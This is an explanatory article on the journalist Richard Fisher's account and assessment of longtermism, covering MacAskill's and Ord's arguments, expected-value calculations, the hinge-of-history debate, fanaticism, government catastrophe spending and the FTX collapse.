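# Richard Fisher on longtermism: his explanation and assessment

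## Richard Fisher and the view he writes about

Richard Fisher is a British science journalist and editor who wrote *The Long View* (2023), a book about how people and societies think about time. Several of his texts discuss longtermism, the ethical view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The view developed among philosophers at the University of Oxford, the best known being William MacAskill and Toby Ord. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good and ranks causes accordingly. Fisher has explained longtermism to general readers with some sympathy, though he does not consider himself a longtermist.

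### Fisher's career and writings

Fisher writes about longtermism as a reporter and editor, not as a moral philosopher. He was a features and news editor at New Scientist, then a senior journalist and managing editor at the BBC, where he wrote and commissioned for BBC Future, its international site for science, technology and health. He spent the academic year 2019–20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Knight Science Journalism fellowship, studying short-termism, the habit of focusing on immediate concerns at the expense of later consequences. He told Knight Science Journalism that society had not worked out "how much sacrifice we are willing to bear" for future generations. He is now a senior editor at the essay magazine Aeon, where he commissions mainly on the physical sciences and technology, and an honorary professor at University College London, where he teaches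 science journalism.

The texts in which he treats longtermism, or prepares the ground for it, are these, in order of date:

- *The perils of short-termism*, an essay for BBC Future, January 2019. Fisher (2019) warned that an inability to see past the news cycle could be among his generation's most dangerous traits. The essay opened Deep Civilisation, a BBC series on what the Long Now Foundation, an American group that promotes long-term thinking, introduced to its readers as "the long view of humanity".
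- An article for BBC Future on the "hinge of history", September 2020. It reports a debate among philosophers over whether people alive now have an unusually large influence on the future.
- *Humanity is stuck in short-term thinking. Here's how we escape*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, 2020, on the causes of short-termism and the ways out of it.
- A newsletter, begun in 2020 as The Long-termist's Field Guide and later renamed The Long View: A Field Guide. Its purpose is to collect ideas and vocabulary for thinking about long stretches of time. Reletter's *The Long View*, a directory entry, lists among its issues one on "the seven dangers of long-term thinking".
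- Fisher's *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it* (2023), an essay for the news site Vox, published in March. This is his most direct discussion of longtermism at article length, and he wrote it to sketch a version that would serve people alive today as well as those to come.
- *The Long View: Why We Need to Transform How the World Sees Time*, published by Wildfire in March 2023. In an article the following month, Fisher gave its aims as understanding the roots of short-termism, the history and psychology of how people think about time, and the ethics of the long term. He also gave a private motive: his daughter Grace could live to see the year 2100, when she would be eighty-six.
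- Interviews about these ideas, among them *Longtermism and Our Future*, an episode of the podcast Converging Dialogues, and Futures Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (2023).

Longtermism takes up a varying share of this work. In *The good ancestor*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, Meduna (2023) called the book a cultural history of humanity's relationship with time but said its focus was the longtermist movement. Fisher's summary on his website doesn't mention the movement and instead covers short-termism, time perception and the personal benefits of thinking long-term. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Vocabulary of Long-term Thinking*, his newsletter's glossary listed "Longtermism (Oxford style)" as one of several meanings of the word "long". So when Fisher praises long-term thinking in general, he is not necessarily endorsing the view that MacAskill and Ord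 defend.

Two other texts are easily mistaken for Fisher's. *What is longtermism and why does it matter?*, which BBC Future published in August 2022, shares its outlet and subject with his work, but MacAskill wrote it to introduce the argument of his own book. The essay argues for longtermism and is not evidence of what Fisher thinks.

The other is *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a book with the same main title as Fisher's. It collects essays on policy, philanthropy and the long-term future. Cargill and John compiled it for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Ord wrote the foreword. In the second chapter, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Hilary Greaves, MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, three philosophers then at Oxford, defend a thesis far more demanding than anything Fisher proposes. Citing "*The Long View*" without an author can therefore mislead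 readers badly.

### What longtermists claim

Fisher opened his Vox essay by asking what to call someone who is not a longtermist. "Longtermism" has referred to more than one claim, so the answer depends on which one the person rejects.

Until 2017 the people who held these views had no shared name for them. They described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could therefore qualify even if it killed nobody. MacAskill (2019) explained in *‘Longtermism’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, why the old label fitted badly. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century has reason to work against it for the sake of people already alive, even with no special concern for the far future. People who care about the far future might also prefer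 to work on moral values or political institutions.

MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017, after Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had started discussions about a better term. He first defined it as the strong view that the value of present actions depends most on their effects on the very long-run future. By 2019 he wanted the word to mean something milder. Even some proponents found the stronger thesis unintuitive, but he guessed that most people would find it attractive to treat the long-run future as one important priority. He pointed out that environmentalists claim that protecting the environment is important, not that it always comes first. In November 2021 he defined longtermism as the view that the long-term future is "a" key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is "the" key moral priority.

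MacAskill openly acknowledged that the choice was partly tactical. He expected support for the mild claim and resistance to the strong one, and he thought wide acceptance of the mild claim would achieve most of what longtermists wanted. At the time, he was also arguing for the strong claim in academic papers.

In Fisher's summary, the case for the mild claim has three premises: people who will live later count morally, they may be very numerous, and what we do now can improve or damage their lives. MacAskill addresses them one at a time in *Longtermism*, a page on his website.

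He supports the first claim with the example of nuclear waste. Nobody thinks it acceptable to leave the waste in a desert in containers that will leak in a few centuries. People store it carefully and mark it, which makes sense only if harming people who do not yet exist is wrong. He supports the second claim by comparing humans with other mammals. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it, and most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born.

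Sceptics are most likely to attack the third premise, because the distant effects of most actions are impossible to foresee. MacAskill concedes this for many actions but argues that some are exceptions. The effect of extinction, for example, is easy to predict, because there would be no future people. Longtermists therefore concentrate on existential risks, which he says include advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pathogens, nuclear war, extreme climate change and global totalitarianism. He adds that a lasting change in humanity's values could have foreseeable effects.

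### From a key priority to the key priority

Someone can accept all three premises and still deny that the long-term future takes priority. Future people might matter, be numerous and have lives we can influence, but the best available project for them might do only slightly more good per pound than the best project for people alive now. Strong longtermism is the view that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. It requires a further claim about how much good we can do for future people compared with people alive now.

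Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state that claim precisely in *The case for strong longtermism* and call it the benefit ratio. Let *N* be the largest benefit that a given sum of money could produce in the near future, say the next hundred years. Let *F* be the largest benefit it could produce after that, leaving out any option that does net harm in the near term. Both are judged on the information available when the decision is made. The claim is that *F* is many times greater than *N*. If so, the options that are close to best overall get most of their value from the far future, and a decision-maker can find them by looking at far-future effects first.

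The argument uses expected value to put numbers on *F* and *N*. An expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, for example, has an expected value of £3. To estimate *N*, Greaves and MacAskill use the example of insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent one death from malaria for about every $4,000 spent. They think this is close to the most good that money can reliably do in the short run.

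For *F*, the chapter by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley has the simplest worked case. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is

0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.

They then cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that reduction would save an expected 50 million lives at $400 each, a tenth of the cost of saving a life with bednets.

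A tenfold advantage is not overwhelming, given how rough the inputs are, but the chapter's other example gives a much larger one. If £1 billion in grants lowered the chance of a catastrophic outcome from artificial intelligence by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, while the same donation to the best short-term charities would save roughly four. The 0.001% is an assumption, though, and the whole advantage depends on it. The size of the future population matters just as much. Greaves and MacAskill cite scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Even if the largest scenarios have only a tiny probability, they account for most of the expected number of future lives.

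The calculations also depend on a position in population ethics, the part of ethics concerned with comparing outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Most of the "lives saved" are those of people who would otherwise never exist, and the calculations count their absence as a loss. On a person-affecting view, it is good to make people's lives better but not good in itself to add happy people, so extinction looks far less bad. Greaves and colleagues accept this but reply that someone with such a view can still be a strong longtermist, because we can also change the likelihood of lasting states other than extinction. For instance, powerful artificial intelligence with bad values could, for a very long time, harm whoever exists. This argument doesn't rely on the asteroid calculation, so it would need new numbers.

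Even a successful calculation would show only which actions are best, and people are not always obliged to do what is best. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a child who asks you to wade into a pond to fetch her football. You may decline, even though her joy might outweigh the discomfort of wet clothes, but you are obliged to wade in if she is drowning. Their principle is that an action becomes a duty when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and any extra personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They hold that efforts for the long-term future meet both conditions. Anyone who doubts that the benefits are so much larger has no reason to accept the duty either.

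### MacAskill, Ord and the Oxford institutes

The drowning child example comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a child from a pond should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, took the argument literally and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance.

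According to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ord met Will Crouch, a like-minded graduate student, in 2009. They had coffee in a graveyard and talked for five hours about giving. Crouch, who took the name MacAskill when he married, helped Ord found Giving What We Can, a charity whose members donate 10 per cent of their earnings to charities they consider effective. So the movement's founders began with disease and poverty, and the far future became a leading concern later.

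Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020. MacAskill, then an associate professor at Oxford according to Shelf Awareness' *William MacAskill* (2022), published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. It makes the case for longtermism to general readers. The book brought longtermism into the headlines, as did the collapse that November of a company set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, whom The Conversation's *Longtermism* described as a prominent financial backer of effective altruism. Fisher's Vox essay and book came out four months after the collapse.

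Much of the academic work came from two Oxford institutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, using a small part of the more than £70 million that the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave the university. Ord joined early and stayed until it closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, and said the faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

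MacAskill and Greaves worked at the other, the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 and brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists. The publications listed in its *History of GPI* include the case for strong longtermism and also several papers by David Thorstad, one of the institute's researchers, that challenge the value longtermists place on reducing existential risk. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Both institutes, now closed, were still open when Fisher wrote about "Oxford style" longtermism.

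## How Fisher explains longtermism and what he finds right in it

Fisher came to longtermism through his work on short-termism. He was looking for people who had found ways to resist it, and moral philosophers were one of several such groups. When he explains their view, he usually starts with his own family before turning to their arguments.

### Short-termism and the year 2100

Fisher (2019) began his January BBC essay by admitting that he often used the date 2100 in stories about climate change or future technology, but rarely considered that his daughter and millions of other people now alive would be there to see it. He wrote that the present takes up too much attention. He cited the investor Esther Dyson's observation that politics runs on terms of office, companies on quarters and financial markets on milliseconds. He also used the sociologist Elise Boulding's phrase "temporal exhaustion"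 for being too worn out by the present to imagine the future.

Fisher first mentioned the philosophers as one of several groups who had come to see short-termism as possibly "the greatest threat our species is facing this century". They were making a moral case for putting distant descendants first. The other groups were researchers mapping the long-term path of the species, artists, and engineers building a clock to run for 10,000 years. The clock belongs to the Long Now Foundation, which quoted the question Fisher drew from all these groups: could we be altruistic enough to care about people we might never live to see? That is close to the longtermist claim that future people matter, but Fisher did not credit it to philosophers in particular.

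He commissioned the rest of the Deep Civilisation series in the same spirit. Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, listed fourteen essays and wrote the last one, on the greatest long-term threats to humanity. Luke Kemp wrote about the collapse of civilisations, and Seth Baum wrote about catastrophes. Other contributors covered religion, art, democracy and evolution.

Fisher has continued to use his daughter as his main example. In his 2023 article on the book, he pictured Grace, who was born in 2013, welcoming 2100 on New Year's Eve with a family of her own. One of his short films for the BBC has the same premise, and he describes it as being about the millions of people "from the next century" who are already alive. He gave a psychological reason for this approach in an interview, *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond* (Ivan, 2023). The psychologists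 Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman have argued that people think of time as distance, so a "far" or "distant" future sounds like a foreign country, and Fisher now avoids both words.

The example effectively counters the feeling that people in 2100 are strangers, but it supports less than longtermists claim. Grace is already alive, so anyone who cares about people living today has a reason to care about her old age. The year 2100 also falls within the century that Greaves and MacAskill count as the near future. Fisher extends his concern beyond that century by pointing out that today's children will have families, most of whose members he will never meet. Longtermists extend theirs by counting people, and give someone born in a million years the same weight as a grandchild. Family feeling probably doesn't stretch that far.

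Near the end of his year at MIT, Fisher spoke to Tsubaki (2020), in *A scientist's opinion*, about what people owe to "strangers living in the future". He mentioned plastics in the ocean, emissions in the atmosphere and nuclear waste in the ground, which he called "malignant heirlooms". MacAskill also uses the example of nuclear waste. Fisher agreed that the inheritance was unpleasant, but said he was still trying to work out how far people today are morally responsible for it.

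### The hinge of history

Three months after that interview, Fisher (2020) asked whether the present could be the most influential time ever, a question that divides longtermists. In *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?*, which BBC Future published on 23 September, he looked at the case for and against the idea and at why the answer matters.

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made population ethics a serious field of study. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He said that science and technology were changing the world faster than ever, and that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. Parfit asserted this in his books without arguing for it. MacAskill examined the claim at length in *Are we living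 at the hinge of history?* (2020) and concluded that it was probably false.

MacAskill describes two views of history under which it could be true. In the "Time of Perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and the danger will last until people become wise enough to handle that power or settle other planets. In "Value Lock-In", someone will invent a technology that lets the people alive at the time fix their values for the rest of time. The usual candidate is artificial intelligence that surpasses humans.

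He then defines how influential a time is as the expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them. He chose this definition because it bears on whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. If civilisation could last for billions of years, waiting two hundred years loses little, so longtermists should save unless the opportunities today are exceptionally good.

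His main argument against the hinge is that it is so improbable to begin with. Before looking at any evidence, MacAskill says, you should regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. The chance that you are one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is

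10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the starting probability that this century is pivotal falls to one in a million trillion. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A medical trial that only just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments that this century is pivotal are informal, and MacAskill doubts that they provide much stronger evidence than such a trial. He thinks anyone persuaded by them should suspect a mistake in the reasoning, as a card player would suspect the shuffle if a pack came out in perfect order.

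The asteroid calculation he published with Greaves and Thornley also uses the figure of a hundred trillion future lives. Such a large number is awkward for longtermists who want urgent action, because a larger future means there is more to protect but makes it less likely that people alive now are unusually well placed to protect it.

MacAskill's other argument is that influence has grown over time. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, took slavery for granted and did not know that an asteroid could end human life. Such a person would have done more good by passing money down to us than by spending it. If scientific and moral knowledge keep improving, we should expect our successors to make better use of our money than we would.

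MacAskill also sees reasons to think that people today may be unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, so any sum spent today is a large share of all available resources. Economic growth is also unusually fast and cannot continue for long. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that the time of greatest influence could easily fall in the next several millennia, but so long a period is not much help in deciding whether to give this year.

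His colleague at the Global Priorities Institute, Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejected both arguments. Parfit's hinge is a time when human survival is in doubt. MacAskill's definition assumes that humanity survives and that an astronomical number of people follow, so if we knew we were at his hinge, there would be no urgency about preventing extinction. Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The starting probability is then an average over all the possible futures, and the short ones dominate it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. The starting probability is then at least

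0.1 × 10⁶ ÷ (7.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 77,000.

That is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Believers in the hinge still need evidence with a factor of roughly 8,500 to get from there to one in ten, but they no longer need a factor of ten million.

Mogensen's objection to the argument from growing influence is that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as investment. MacAskill includes time spent recruiting more altruists, yet he treats the chance to shape lasting values in 1600 as a possible case of direct influence. If investment means anything done to achieve a distant result, then all longtermist work is investment, which leaves no choice between spending and investing. A tighter definition might solve this problem, but the point about averaging is harder to answer.

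Fisher's later position is closest to the Time of Perils view. In an extract from *The Long View*, he writes that the coming years "could mark a turning point", with humanity either destroying itself for lack of long-term thinking or flourishing for millions of years. MacAskill's arguments hardly apply to this claim, because Fisher says only "could" and does not rank this century above later ones.

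### The philosophers in *The Long View*

The book appears to portray longtermists favourably. Meduna, reviewing it for the New Zealand Listener, named philosophers "who pledge to give away some of their earnings" among the people Fisher brings to life. The book also features company bosses who put their workers' welfare before profit and the Bronze Age people who cut the White Horse of Uffington into a hillside. Meduna said that Fisher does not proselytise and that he acknowledges the controversy over the movement's more technological side, which the review links to Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley billionaires.

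Ord and MacAskill both give away part of their income, as they pledged to. MacAskill said in an interview for Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022) that he started by donating more than 10% of his annual income to global health charities. This giving is good evidence that both men are sincere, but it doesn't support putting the far future first, because global health charities help people who are alive now.

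Fisher also writes in the extract that most of the people he has met who study the end of the world are "not doomist at all". They think about catastrophe because they believe a long-term perspective can prevent it, and the prospect of a flourishing future often motivates them. He recommends one of their terms, "existential hope", the idea that radical turns for the better could happen if people prepare for them. He then quotes Ord, for whom an end to suffering and unfairness would be "just a lower bound on how good life could be".

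His article on the book is cooler in tone. It describes longtermists as "quantitatively minded thinkers" whose view is "rooted in trade-offs, economic principles and thought experiments". Both descriptions fit Ord, whose best-known contribution to the subject is a numerical estimate.

### Ord's one-in-six estimate

In the same article, Fisher lists the kinds of headline in which he has seen the date 2100. One puts the odds of human extinction by that date at one in six. He doesn't name a source, but the figure matches Ord's estimate in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom* (2020) that the risk this century is about one in six, the odds of Russian roulette.

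The headline refers only to extinction, but Ord's one-in-six estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a permanent tyranny and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. People would still exist in both of those cases, so his estimate for extinction alone is lower than one in six. Ord may have encouraged the confusion by also speaking of humanity "ending its story".

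The estimate is partly a calculation and partly a judgement. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, their chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1%. Human-made risk began with nuclear weapons in 1945, and Ord puts the total risk for the twentieth century at around 1%. For this century he has no comparable record, and he points out that nobody can run the experiment a thousand times and count how many Earths are lost.

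According to MacAskill, almost two-thirds of the total risk Ord estimates in *The Precipice* comes from misaligned superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than humans that pursues goals at odds with theirs. Anyone who dismissed that danger entirely would put the total risk at little more than a third of Ord's figure.

Even so, if the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. Ord concludes that people must bring the risk down and keep it down. More generally, Fisher notes that his headlines present 2100 as a milestone in a worsening world, but he refuses to treat this as a reason for resignation.

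### Where Fisher agrees with the longtermists

Fisher shares the longtermists' concern for people not yet born. In the 2023 article he counts longtermism among the many "long views" he found around the world, all of which, he says, ask people to consider "the plight of future generations". In *To make the present feel more meaningful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader welcomed his Vox essay as a change from media articles that focus on where longtermism might lead if taken to extremes.

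He also says that the philosophers' approach "promises a novel way of seeing our ethical priorities", though he adds that it is not the only way to think long-term. Worry about human extinction is not new. Ord traces it to a lecture by H. G. Wells around 1900, and then to Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and the atomic scientists after 1945.

The novelty more likely lies in a comparison that Parfit made in 1984 and Ord retells, between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because only the death of everyone also removes all the generations that would have followed. Most people think it is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Someone who agrees with Parfit will care a great deal about whether a remnant survives, while someone who sees no loss in people never being born has much less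 reason to care.

Fisher can agree with Ord on catastrophic risk without settling that dispute. A disaster this century would harm his daughter and everyone else alive at the time, which is reason enough to prevent it. The numbers matter more when the danger is far off or very unlikely, and when the money could help someone today.

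## Fisher's reservations about large numbers, present needs and FTX

In his March 2023 Vox essay, *To make the present feel more meaningful, think beyond it*, Fisher discusses the choice between helping people today and protecting people who may never exist. He reports the fears of longtermism's critics without saying how far he shares them. His own objections are milder and mostly concern how longtermists frame the choice.

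### The critics' objections and Fisher's own

Critics complain, in Fisher's summary, that longtermists put the combined well-being of more than 100 trillion hypothetical people ahead of the eight billion now alive. The philosopher Alice Crary similarly argued in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that the number of future people drowns out present suffering. Fisher also fears two outcomes if people took the reasoning to an extreme. One is "mathematical blackmail", in which the numbers become an excuse for neglecting people today. The other is that believers could do real harm through "fanatical acts" intended to remove some tiny probability of danger in the deep future.

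Fisher himself rejects the idea that everyone must choose between longtermism and neartermism, which gives priority to present problems such as poverty, disease and factory farming. Effective altruists rank causes by how important they are, how neglected they are and how much progress extra effort could bring. A ranking has to put something second, so anyone who won't put the future first looks like a neartermist. Fisher thinks this "apparently zero-sum framing" may partly explain why longtermism became so controversial. He calls himself neither a longtermist nor a neartermist, and doesn't believe that caring about the long term has to come at the expense of the present. He also describes adding up well-being across all of time as a "god-like" view, and prefers Edmund Burke's picture of a partnership between generations.

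None of this contradicts the three premises of the mild claim. Fisher is persuasive about attention, because a parent who thinks about 2100 need not care any less about homelessness. In the interview with Ivan, he recalled that when his son was stillborn he needed to be "present minded" for his family, though looking ahead also helped. He is less persuasive about money. A donor can spend each pound only once, so they must still rank future people against people alive now whenever the best project for each group is different.

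### A sum with 100 trillion people

Fisher gives no calculation to explain "mathematical blackmail". The following illustration is not his, but it shows how the argument works. Suppose 100 trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction. A government can either cut the risk of extinction by one in a million or save a million people for certain. The first option is worth

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million expected lives.

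That is a hundred times what the second option achieves. But in 999,999 cases out of a million, a government that chooses the first option lets a million people die and prevents nothing. The comparison to blackmail fits because the threatened loss is so large that hardly any claim by living people can outweigh it.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya applies the same probability to a harsher case in *The New Moral Mathematics*. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, would require us to kill a million people if that took 0.0001% off the chance of extinction and had no other bad effects. A longtermist can avoid this conclusion by holding that people have rights that no gain in total well-being can override. But a rule against killing would not protect the million people in the illustration, because the government fails to save them rather than killing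 them. Setiya also accepts that someone who rejects utilitarianism may still have to treat total well-being as a vital part of ethics.

Like the asteroid calculation, this one values an extra person's existence as much as a rescue. On a person-affecting view, only the eight billion people alive today count. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk then saves 8,000 of them in expectation, while the alternative saves a million for certain, 125 times as many. But the government should choose the cut in extinction risk even if a future life counts for only about a hundredth as much as a present one.

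Some theories of population don't add up lives at all. On the average view, for example, one population is better than another if its members are better off on average. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that such theories may support the longtermist conclusion anyway, because the world contains a vast number of lives that our choices cannot affect. Suppose there are *Z* such lives with average well-being *a*, and someone adds *n* lives at level *w*. The average rises by

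*n*(*w* − *a*) ÷ (*Z* + *n*).

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *a*) ÷ *Z*, so doubling the number of extra people doubles the gain, as it would under simple addition. The argument works only if the background population is enormous. Far fewer than 100 trillion humans have ever lived, so it works here only if animals count too.

The illustration also favours the future because it counts the million people rescued today but leaves out their descendants. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that it is not, in standard population models.

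### Fanaticism and the "train to crazy town"

The sum treats a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 trillion people as equal to saving 100 million for certain. Anyone who reasons this way about every probability is open to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any certain outcome, however good, there is a better gamble with a tiny chance of something vastly greater. With 10⁴⁵ future lives, the largest figure Greaves and MacAskill cite, cutting the risk of extinction by an undetectable one part in 10³⁰ would be worth 10¹⁵ expected lives, more than 100,000 times the present world population.

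Fisher borrows a phrase from effective altruists, who call following such reasoning to its end "taking the train all the way to crazy town". The train starts from a principle that most people accept, such as that future people matter. An early stop might be spending more on pandemic prevention, and a later one might be giving up on malaria nets to pay for it. At the end of the line, people alive now must accept any loss for a minute change in the odds. It is hard to find a reason to get off at one stop that did not already apply at the stop before.

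One approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Few people would deny that we should choose the dominant option. Tarsney argues that because we are very unsure how much value the universe contains whatever we do, a long shot with a huge payoff can dominate a sure gain. To dominate a sure gain of one unit, the long shot needs a probability of at least about one divided by the scale of that uncertainty. Tarsney takes the scale to be at least a billion units, which puts the threshold at no more than one in a billion. A reasonable person may refuse a gamble whose probability is below the threshold.

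One in a million looks well above that threshold, but the sure gain in the illustration is a million lives. If one life is one unit and the scale is a billion, the threshold rises to one in a thousand, and the government may save the million people. The gamble could dominate only if the scale were at least a trillion lives. Tarsney thinks the true scale is much larger than a billion, so the principle may still favour the gamble. The principle therefore gives critics a point at which they can reject such gambles, but that point may not come early enough for them.

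### What the weaker versions demand

Fisher reports two replies from longtermists, and the first is that weaker versions of the philosophy require much less. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation he co-founded, MacAskill guessed that perhaps 0.1% of society's resources go to the long-term future and said he would be "a very happy man" if the share reached 1%. Other purposes would still receive 99%, so it is hard to call this neglect of the present.

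The reply would be stronger if the theory gave a reason to keep the share at 1%. MacAskill told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he thought strong longtermism was more likely true than not, although he was defending only the weaker view. His doubts about the strong view give him a reason not to impose it on others, but they don't limit spending. A critic can fairly ask whether 1% is the goal or only a first step.

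Other critics object even to the mild view. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of *What We Owe the Future* on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, traces both versions to the utilitarian idea that the right response to value is to maximise it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who reaches the mild view by adding up lives, but it doesn't apply to people who simply think the future deserves a larger share of attention, as many supporters of climate policy do.

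### Protecting people alive today

The second reply is that work against existential risk benefits people now as well as later. Fisher says that if the world ended, people alive now would be the first to suffer. Shulman and Thornley work out how much this reply can justify in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

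Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they say its best-known argument "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. They might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that someone could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Voters would remove a government that tried this, so a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument.

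They then ask what the United States should spend if it gives no weight to future generations. Using Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

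Their proposed measures include better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, then puts a price on the benefit:

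- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive in 2025. Their share is about $517 billion, still more than the cost.

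The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number here. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low estimate and think 0.5 is more realistic, but they have no record of past catastrophes to check it against. The margin is also modest, since the package's costs would exceed its benefits to Americans alive today if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 points. However, they use cautious values for a life and for the discount rate, and leave out people in other countries.

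The same method gives a very different answer in the earlier illustration. For a catastrophe that kills five people in nine, cutting the risk by one in a million would save about 180 American lives in expectation, so any government using cost-benefit analysis would save the million people instead. The method therefore supports a lot of spending on catastrophes without making the size of the future decisive in every case.

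It does leave some longtermist projects without funding. Shulman and Thornley call these "pure longtermist goods". Their main example is refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and start again. A refuge would save very few people alive today, but it could save the whole human future. They suggest that governments spend only as much on these goods as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. They argue that longtermists should accept that limit in politics even when their own theory would justify spending more.

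This largely supports Fisher's belief that nobody has to choose between the present and the future. Many of the same policies serve both, at least while governments spend so little on either. The two aims differ on the refuges, where someone who cares about people not yet born must decide how much money that concern is worth.

### FTX and the Future Fund

The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Bankman-Fried, put longtermism in the headlines. In late 2022, a leaked balance sheet from his trading firm, Alameda Research, led customers to rush to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy that November. MacAskill estimated in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) that more than a million people had been unable to withdraw their money. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues pleaded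 guilty to fraud, and a jury convicted him in late 2023. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison, according to Swell AI's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, a podcast transcript.

FTX was connected to longtermism through the Future Fund, a branch of its charitable foundation devoted to reducing existential risk. MacAskill advised the fund during 2022. He describes the role as unpaid and part-time, and says he helped with strategy, hiring and the fund's name. Democracy Journal's *The Long Long Long Run* places him in the fund's "core team". According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised.

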